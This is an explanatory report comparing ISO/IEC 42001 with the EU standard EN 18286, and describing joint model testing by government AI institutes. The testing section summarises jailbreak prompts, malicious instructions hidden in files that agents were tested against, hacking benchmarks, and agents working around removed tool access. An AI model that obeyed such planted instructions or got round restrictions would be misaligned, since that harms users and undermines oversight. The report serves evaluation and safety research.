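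ISO/IEC 42001 "avoids specific guidance on management processes", so two makers of résumé scorers could assess the same risk in different ways and both conform.

### What a certificate shows

ISO and IEC write the standard but leave certification to bodies such as BSI and Bureau Veritas. National accreditation bodies check that these certifiers are competent. An auditor normally reads the firm's documents first, then interviews staff and samples records to see whether the firm follows its own procedures. A certificate usually lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year in between.

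If the scorer has an impact ratio of 0.75 for women, the auditor would check that the firm measured it as planned and that the responsible manager reviewed it. The auditor would not normally rerun the test, and the standard sets no minimum ratio.

The certificate may not cover the team that built the scorer. Under the definitions in CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 42001*, the "organization" can be just the part of a company within the chosen scope, so a buyer needs to read the scope printed on the certificate. The auditor would also visit about three times in three years, while a maker that retrains its model every month would release 36 versions.

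A certificate still has some value because, if an applicant complains, an investigator is more likely to find a dated test result and a named person who approved the release. ISO/IEC claims little more than this, saying that a conforming organisation can generate evidence of "its responsibility and accountability".

### Why the EU wrote a separate standard

Europe has adopted ISO/IEC 42001, but not for the AI Act. CEN approved it without changes on 13 March 2026 as EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026, and standards bodies in 34 countries had until September to make it a national standard. The "EN" prefix could mislead a buyer because it marks any European standard, while the Commission has cited only EN 18286 for quality management under the Act.

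CEN has a long-standing agreement with ISO, the Vienna Agreement, and CENELEC has a similar one with IEC. Under these agreements, the European bodies can adopt a finished international text or develop one jointly with their international counterparts. The agreements aim to avoid duplicate work and reduce barriers to trade, according to The European Files. JTC 21, the committee drafting the EU's AI standards, uses international texts for some supporting subjects, including event logging. But ETUC reported that in 2024 the committee declined to jointly develop two central standards, on risk management and trustworthiness, because of "the specificities of the European context".

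In slides from 2024, the European Commission told standards bodies to build on ISO and IEC work without compromising full alignment with EU values. The gap between international standards and the AI Act looked manageable at first. *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan* (Soler Garrido, Fano Yela and colleagues, 2023) found that the international standards then under consideration partly covered the Act's requirements, and that European bodies already planned to fill many of the gaps.

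Opinion on ISO/IEC 42001 was less favourable once the Act was final. The blogger adamleonsmith reports in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that the EU's AI Office indicated in May 2024 that the standard did not fully match the final text. That October the Joint Research Centre described the standard as "not aligned in objectives and approach", but thought a European standard could reuse some of its clauses.

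### How the two standards differ

ISO/IEC 42001 and the October 2025 draft of EN 18286, available on the website of the Greek standards body ELOT, define risk differently. ISO/IEC 42001 defines it as the "effect of uncertainty", which can be good or bad. The EU draft defines it as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and harm includes interference with people's fundamental rights. The drafters may have changed details before adoption.

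Suppose a fault in the scorer wrongly rejects 200 applicants a year. The maker expects complaints to cost it €20,000 and a repair to cost €300,000. Measured against the maker's own objectives, the risk is small and the repair is a waste of money. Under the EU draft, the maker must consider how many people lose a chance of work, how serious that is and whether anyone can put it right, and its own costs are not part of the draft's definition of risk.

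The Joint Research Centre objects that international standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisations using AI. This objection is slightly overstated for ISO/IEC 42001, which requires a separate assessment of effects on individuals and society. A certified maker would have to consider the 200 applicants, though the standard does not specify how much weight to give them.

The two standards also cover different things, although both address an organisation. ISO/IEC 42001 is about whether the firm manages AI well. The EU draft, EN 18286, defines quality as meeting regulatory requirements and sets duties for each AI system the firm provides. For every version of the scorer, the provider must be able to find the matching instructions, technical documentation and customers. An employer that only uses the scorer could obtain an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but EN 18286 is for providers.

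ISO/IEC 42001 gives a firm the most freedom in deciding how much risk to tolerate, because the firm sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. adamleonsmith explains that a harmonised standard cannot leave such choices, for example which controls to select from a list, to the provider's discretion. But the EU draft still lets the provider set the "numerical limits, ranges or other suitable and verifiable measures" by which its system passes a test, and the Act itself requires only that the remaining risk be "judged to be acceptable". An authority can, however, reject a European provider's limit for failing to meet the law, whereas an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor mainly checks a firm's limit against the firm's own policy and the requirements it has identified.

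The EU draft's clause on consultation only recommends considering it, although an example attached to the clause describes consulting workers as "essential" when a firm develops a system to recruit them.

### How far the WTO rule reaches

A country whose firms hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates might complain that the EU makes those firms follow a second system. The complaint would most naturally rely on Article 2.4 of the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade. Article 2.4 requires governments that need technical regulations to use relevant international standards as a basis for them, unless the standards would be "ineffective or inappropriate" for achieving a legitimate objective, for reasons such as climate, geography or technology.

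The complaint might fail before reaching that exception. The agreement covers goods, while a separate treaty covers services, and a résumé scorer that employers open in a browser looks more like a service. Also, Article 2.4 applies only to compulsory rules, and EN 18286 is voluntary. The complaining country could instead challenge the AI Act's compulsory quality-management duty, or rely on the agreement's code of good practice, which has a similar rule for bodies that write voluntary standards.

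If a panel considered the exception, the burden of proof would favour the EU. In 2002 Peru challenged an EU regulation that reserved the name "sardines" for a single species, although an international food standard allowed other species to be sold under that name with a suitable label. The WTO's Appellate Body held that the complaining country must show that the international standard would be effective and appropriate. Peru showed this, because a label such as "Pacific sardines" would inform shoppers well enough. It would be harder to show that ISO/IEC 42001 protects job applicants as the AI Act intends, because a firm can conform to the standard with a risk limit that the Act would not allow.

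The agreement's list of legitimate objectives includes health, safety and the prevention of deceptive practices. It does not mention fundamental rights, but the list is open. In a 2014 dispute over seal products, decided under the WTO's general agreement on goods, the Appellate Body accepted moral concern about animal welfare as a ground for an EU ban, though it faulted how the EU applied it. Adjudicators who accepted that ground would find it hard to reject protection against discrimination at work as a legitimate objective.

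The exception does not let a government ignore an international standard altogether, because Article 2.4 also covers the "relevant parts" of one. To show that it drew on such parts, the EU can point to the draft of EN 18286, whose notes mark several clauses as modified from ISO/IEC 42001 and one passage as identical. A government that declared its values to be different and wrote its own standard from scratch would have a weaker defence.

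### What a crosswalk matches, and what it misses

A crosswalk is a table that matches the clauses of one standard or framework to those of another, so a firm can see what existing work it can reuse. In 2023 Singapore and NIST published one between Singapore's AI Verify testing framework and the NIST framework. Both frameworks are voluntary, so a loose match does little harm. The draft of EN 18286 contains a crosswalk to ISO/IEC 42001. Mistakes there matter more because a firm may rely on it to meet a legal duty.

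That table mostly matches headings. It pairs the "Planning" clauses of the two texts, although they cover different risks. In ISO/IEC 42001, planning includes assessing the risks of the AI. In the EU draft, planning concerns the risk that the quality management system itself will fail. The draft includes a note against confusing this with the risks of the AI system, which it covers two clauses later. A firm that ticked off the row because it had assessed its scorer would not have done the planning the EU draft describes.

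The table also misses a match. It shows no ISO/IEC 42001 counterpart for the EU draft's clause on operation and control. Within that clause, however, is the passage that the drafters describe as identical to part of clause 10.2 of ISO/IEC 42001. It requires documented evidence of two things:

- the nature of any nonconformities and what the firm did about them
- the results of any corrective action

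A nonconformity is a failure to meet a requirement. Suppose the maker has promised in its AI policy to act if the impact ratio for women falls below 0.70, and the latest test gives 0.75. The figure is within the maker's own limit, so under ISO/IEC 42001 there is no nonconformity to record unless some other requirement applies.

If the 0.75 results from biased training data that the AI Act required the maker to correct, the maker has a nonconformity and must record it in the form ISO/IEC 42001 prescribes. This is because the EU draft defines a requirement as something stated and obligatory, and the Act's duties are obligatory whatever the maker wrote in its policy.

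The draft also requires the provider to tell the relevant parties, which may include authorities, distributors and the employers using the scorer. The correction may involve disabling or recalling the software. Under ISO/IEC 42001 alone, the record could stay in the firm's files until the next audit.

The crosswalk would still save the maker from keeping two registers of failures. The maker could add columns to its existing register for the legal provision breached and the authority informed. But it would have to look up both in the Act, because the matching words don't identify either.

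### Why a kettle's test report crosses borders

Mutual recognition is an agreement by which one jurisdiction accepts test results or certificates issued in another. It can work well, as it does in electrical safety. Under a scheme run by the IEC, a laboratory in Seoul can test a kettle against the international standard for household appliances, and certifiers in other participating countries can use its report to approve the kettle without repeating most of the tests.

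The laboratory measures, among other things, how much current leaks to the parts of the kettle people touch, using a circuit specified in the standard. A second laboratory would get nearly the same number. The scheme checks the laboratories' competence, and every participating country wants to protect users from electric shock. Where countries differ, as with plugs and voltages, the scheme lists the differences, and the laboratory tests for them separately. The kettle also doesn't change after it is sold.

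Two laboratories could test the same résumé scorer and get different impact ratios without either making a mistake. One might find a ratio of 0.92 using applications for nursing jobs, while the other finds 0.74 using applications for engineering jobs. Without an agreed test population, a foreign regulator cannot tell from either number how the scorer would perform for employers in its own country. An accreditation body would also struggle to approve a laboratory for a method that nobody has defined. The EU's general standard on accuracy was still a new project in August 2026.

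Some agreements between governments do not require common rules. Under these agreements, a laboratory in the exporting country can test products against the importing country's requirements. The exporter can then use one laboratory for both markets, but still needs a separate test for each. This would help little with hiring software in the EU, where providers assess their own systems and there is usually no outside certificate to recognise.

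Certificates for management systems are already recognized across borders because accreditation bodies accept one another's work. An auditor in any country can check whether a manager reviewed a report on time, without any agreement on what a good result would have been. This makes the certificate easy to recognize abroad, but it also means a foreign regulator can learn little from it about the scoring system.

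### One hiring tool in three markets

Suppose the maker of the scorer holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and sells to employers in the EU, South Korea and Colorado. In the EU, CEN-CENELEC gives hiring as a key example of high-risk AI, and the provider must meet the AI Act's requirements on risk, data, human oversight and accuracy. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, treats hiring as a "high-impact" use and requires a risk-management plan, explanations of results where technically feasible, human supervision, records, and advance notice to users. Colorado's replacement act relies on transparency, documentation and consumer rights.

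| What the maker has | EU | South Korea | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Supporting evidence, without a presumption of conformity | Supporting evidence for the risk-management plan | Little use, as the new act has no risk-management duty |
| Assessment of risks to applicants | Reuse, after checking it against the Act's definition of risk | Reuse in the plan | Not required by the act |
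| Description of data and scoring criteria | Expand into full technical documentation | Shorten into an explanation | Adapt to the documentation duties |
| Procedure for human review | Reuse, and test that it works | Reuse | Check against consumers' rights |
| Impact ratios from past customers | Test again on European applicants | Test again on Korean applicants | Reuse if the applicants are similar |
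| Notices | Rewrite | Rewrite | Rewrite |

The maker can reuse most of its descriptions and procedures but few of its conclusions. If the ratio for women is 0.75, it might have to correct the data before selling the scorer in the EU. In South Korea, it would need to address the figure in its risk-management plan. Colorado removed from its AI law the duty of care that would have required a response, though ordinary discrimination law still applies to the employer.

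Some of the repeated testing would be needed even if the three laws were identical. A scorer that treats men and women alike on English résumés from Denver may not do so on Korean résumés, which can differ in format and in the experience applicants list.

The maker could save work by preparing the EU file first and basing the shorter Korean and Colorado documents on it, but the EU deadline comes last. The Korean duties already apply, and Colorado's begin in January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays them, while the EU's high-risk duties don't apply to hiring tools until December 2027. A small firm will probably prepare the Korean and Colorado documents first, and may then have to redo its risk assessment for the EU.

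### The case for divergence

These repeated costs are a good argument for common rules, especially for small firms, which spread them over fewer sales. But some of the rules differ because the governments want different things. The EU wants a provider to reduce risks to applicants before selling the product. Colorado chose to drop a similar duty and rely more on what consumers know and can demand. A single text for both would have to impose the duty in Colorado, remove it in the EU, or be vague enough for each government to interpret in its own way.

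Different rules also let governments learn from one another's mistakes. New York City's experience suggested that employers may avoid publishing a poor audit result, and Connecticut later left out compulsory audits but let courts consider evidence of testing. If every jurisdiction had copied New York's law in 2021, nobody would have had an alternative to compare it with. Similarly, if the EU had accepted ISO/IEC 42001 as sufficient, firms could have complied with European rules while setting their own risk tolerance, before anyone had seen how companies used that freedom.

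This argument depends on comparable results. If one country counts applicants whom the tool recommends, another counts those who are interviewed and a third publishes nothing, their legislators can learn little about which law works. Governments could avoid much of this problem by agreeing on a method of measurement and letting each legislature set its own requirements. For hiring tools, they could start with a common format for reporting the number of applicants and the selection rate in each group. One jurisdiction might then require a minimum ratio of 0.80, another might require publication, and the maker could use the same calculation for both. The EU and California already do something similar for the largest models, since both measure training computation in FLOP but set different thresholds.

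## Joint testing by government AI institutes

AI institutes from nine countries and the EU have worked on common measurement methods since 2024, partly by testing models together. In their first exercise, three institutes put the same maths questions to the same model and got scores more than five percentage points apart. They traced the gap to their own software and closed most of it. No institute has to accept another's results.

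### A network without regulatory powers

The institutes launched their network in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) calls its members "technical organisations". They come from Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Commission. The network cannot fine a developer or stop a release. One member, the EU's AI Office, can restrict access to a model, but that power comes from the AI Act.

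In December 2025 the members renamed their network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025) quotes the official reason, a "re-focus" on long-term priorities, especially testing methods. The joint exercises already focused on methods, which according to all three reports mattered more than the models' scores.

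### The pilot: one model in three laboratories

In October and November 2024, the US, UK and Singapore institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They used GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer. The US institute also ran a test in 14 languages. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports the results and says that GSM8K and SQuAD2.0 were probably saturated.

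| Institute | GSM8K (% correct) | SQuAD2.0 (F1 score, %) | Prompt used for SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2 (at first 89.9) | 77.5 | Basic instructions, four worked examples |
| UK | 94.8 | 73.3 | Basic instructions, no examples |
| US | 96.4 | 82.7 | Detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning |

On GSM8K, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason before answering. Their programs differed in how they extracted the answer from the reply and how long a reply they allowed. A model could solve a problem correctly and still be marked wrong, for instance because it reached the length limit before writing the final number. The institutes found these scoring problems only after exchanging code and reading each other's logs.

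The reading test had no such bug. It was scored by F1, which combines how much of the model's answer is right with how much of the right answer it contains. The US score was 9.4 points above the British one, and the US team had spent more time improving its prompt. If a law set a pass mark of 80%, the model would pass in the US laboratory and fail in the other two.

### From ten languages to agents

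Singapore led the main part of the second exercise, in February 2025, with Japan as co-lead. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in English and nine other languages. The full English set had 699 prompts on privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and jailbreaks, which are attempts to get round a model's safeguards. Testers used only part of this set for some languages.

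Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages, and native speakers at the institutes marked the answers. On average, 85.1% of one model's answers were acceptable, compared with 73.7% of the other's. Most languages scored slightly lower than English, except on privacy, where the best other language scored about 8 points higher than English for one model and 14 for the other.

The third exercise, published in July 2025, tested agents, models that plan and use tools to carry out a task. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which used 156 tasks in each of nine languages. An agent passed by refusing a malicious request, ignoring a malicious instruction hidden in a file, or doing a harmless task safely. The two models passed 46% and 23% of the time on average. These rates are well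 below those of the second exercise, but the models and tasks had changed, so the comparison only suggests that agents are harder to make safe.

A high pass rate could also reflect agents' inability to complete harmful tasks. Canada's institute found that agents that began a harmful task often completed it in English but only partly in Farsi, because they could not use the translated tools. It expects the models to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language.

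For the cybersecurity part, the UK, the EU AI Office and Australia tested two other models, E and F. They used two benchmarks, Cybench (40 hacking puzzles) and Intercode (79), and changed one setting at a time. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no later joint exercise published by October 2026.

### How one model gets two scores

Two institutes that test the same agent on the same tasks can get different scores if they use different prompts. When testers added a worked example to Model F's instructions, its success rate on Intercode fell from 56.5% to 50.8%. This drop may be partly chance, since a statistical analysis of all the cybersecurity runs found no significant effect of prompts, but the gap between prompts on the pilot's reading test was larger.

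Each institute also chooses a sampling temperature, which controls how often the model picks a less likely next word. Model E's average score on Intercode fell by about 39% as testers raised the temperature from 0.55 to 1.15. Model F was less sensitive, perhaps because other settings stopped it from choosing very unlikely words at any temperature. Two institutes that both report a temperature of 1.0 may therefore be running different tests if their other settings differ. The report's summary says that F's score fell, which contradicts the report's own analysis.

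Scores also depend on the tools agents can use. Success rates fell somewhat when testers removed direct access to either Python or the command line, though the agents often found a workaround, such as starting Python from the command line. Faulty tasks can lower scores more. The instructions for one Intercode puzzle said to open "encrypt.txt", but the file was called "encrypt.py", and the mistake caused four of ten attempts to fail. An institute that corrected the name would report a higher score for the same model.

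Results can depend on how a task is translated and which country's law the graders apply. Kenya's institute wrote ten fraud tasks for the third exercise, some of which mentioned M-Pesa, a Kenyan mobile payment service. The Hindi version replaced M-Pesa with India's Airtel Money, which is more natural for Hindi speakers but may not be equally familiar to the model. In the second exercise, Canada's institute marked the Cantonese answers under Canadian law. One prompt was meant to tempt the model into infringing the copyright in T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright had expired in Canada in 2016. A grader in a country where copyright lasts for 70 years after the author's death might have marked the same answer as unacceptable.

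Finally, either people or a judge model like the one in MASK must grade the results. In the second exercise, the judge model and human graders disagreed most often in Japanese, on 18.9% of answers. In tests of agents, disagreement ranged from 15% to 41%, depending on the judge model and the language.

The same disagreement rate can change a score by very different amounts. Suppose human graders pass 46 of 100 tasks and the judge disagrees on 25. If the judge passed all 25 and the humans failed them, its total is 71 passes. If it failed all 25 and the humans passed them, its total is 21. If the errors cancel out, the score barely changes. The judges in the third exercise were usually more lenient than people, but both were stricter in Mandarin, so one correction would not work for every language.

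Human graders are not fully reliable either. In the third exercise, they disagreed about whether an agent may send a patient's personal data to a doctor without anonymising it.

### Why a threshold needs a number of attempts

Most of these differences move a score by a few points or a few tens of points. The number of attempts can move it much further. If an agent has a probability *p* of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in *k* attempts is:

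P = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

An agent with a 30% chance of solving a task on each attempt has an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of solving it at least once in five attempts, and a 97% chance in ten.

Suppose a law imposes stricter safeguards on any model that solves at least half of a set of hacking tasks, and this agent has a 30% chance of solving each one. An institute that allows one attempt per task reports about 30%, so the stricter safeguards don't apply. An institute that allows five attempts and counts any success reports about 83%, so they do. Both measurements are correct, so the law needs to specify the number of attempts as well as the threshold.

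A law that required five attempts would also have to specify how to combine them. Otherwise, a third institute might run each task five times and report the average, which would again be about 30%, but with less random error.

An institute also cannot use the formula to convert another institute's overall score without the results for each task. A different agent might solve 30% of the tasks every time and never solve the rest, so it would score 30% whether it had one attempt or five. In the cybersecurity tests, about half the Intercode tasks (49% for Model E and 57% for Model F) had both successes and failures among their ten attempts, and the counting rule would matter for all of those tasks.

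The right way to score repeated attempts depends on the danger. Someone cracking a stolen file at home can try again after each failure and needs only one success, which is a reason to count success on any attempt. If a failed attempt would alert the victim, the success rate for a single attempt is closer to the real risk.

### What the institutes have agreed

The members have turned some of these lessons into shared advice. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published in February 2026 by Britain's AI Security Institute, says members agreed that evaluators should state their objective beforehand, explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the test, and give the uncertainty of each score. Members had not agreed on how flexible a reporting template should be, or on how to test a complete AI system instead of the model inside it.

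In July 2026 the institutes met in Seoul and completed their first best-practice document, which gives outside evaluators advice on choosing benchmarks, settings and scoring criteria, and on keeping logs. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the document should make evaluations easier to compare. Further guidance will concentrate on agents, where the joint tests found the widest disagreement between automated judges and people.

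The evidence behind this advice is still thin. The pilot offers the clearest comparison between laboratories, but it used one model and easy benchmarks. Singapore ran the main tests in the two language exercises, and the main results came from one run per model and language. However, Japan and Australia repeated the second exercise in Japanese and Mandarin to check the effect of a different computing set-up.

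Common methods also do not create mutual recognition of test results. If Britain's institute tested a model and found little risk, the EU AI Office could still run its own evaluation and reach the opposite conclusion. A shared method would save the Office some work, because it could read the British logs and repeat a sample of the tasks before deciding whether to repeat them all.

Some members may lack the means to do even that. Adan and colleagues coded each institute's role and found that those leading an exercise always ran the models too. They found no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any exercise. Kenya wrote its own fraud tasks, but Singapore ran them and supplied the scoring guides. The automatic judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so Kenya had especially good reason to check them. It is unclear from the records whether Kenya and Canada chose these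 roles. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant have direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the exercise.

The institutes may have found it easier to cooperate because their test results had no legal force. Singapore later found that its first GSM8K score was 6.3 points too low, and it could correct the error openly because no product depended on the result. If a score could keep a model off the market, the developer's lawyers would ask for the test logs, and an institute might be less willing to share them with other institutes.

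### Secrecy and politics

Only the pilot report shows which model received which score, so most of the published scores are of little use to a regulator or buyer. The second report names both models but doesn't show which scores belong to which, and the third names neither model. This is suitable for an exercise about methods, but a law that relied on joint tests would need results tied to named models.

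Secret test questions are harder to avoid. Canada's institute argues for openness by default, with exceptions for material such as datasets on chemical weapons or cyberattacks. Secrecy also prevents models from being trained on the questions. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* describes a US scheme, launched in July 2026, that scores models on data their developers never see. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports on DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with the US institute and also withholds from model developers.

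Suppose the US institute reports that a model scores 67% on a hidden test, and a British official doubts the figure. The official can't rerun the test without the questions. The US institute could share them in confidence, but each extra copy makes a leak more likely. It could also rerun the test for Britain, but Britain would then have to trust the institute whose result its official doubted.

That trust depends partly on politics. The US institute helped lead the pilot but took no part in the third exercise, although the other members used its version of Cybench. The institute was first called the AI Safety Institute, then CAISI, and by October 2026 the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The UK's July 2026 list of members still includes the US.

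China has never been a member of the network, so no Chinese institute helped decide which answers were acceptable when the network tested models in Mandarin and Cantonese. Australia and Canada did some of that testing. China's own standard would mark some of the answers differently, for example where they harm the "national image", and the US separately tests Chinese models for agreement with official narratives. Chinese regulators could still adopt the network's advice on attempts, temperature and logs, because it doesn't depend on political positions such as those on Taiwan, but they would have no vote when the members revise it.
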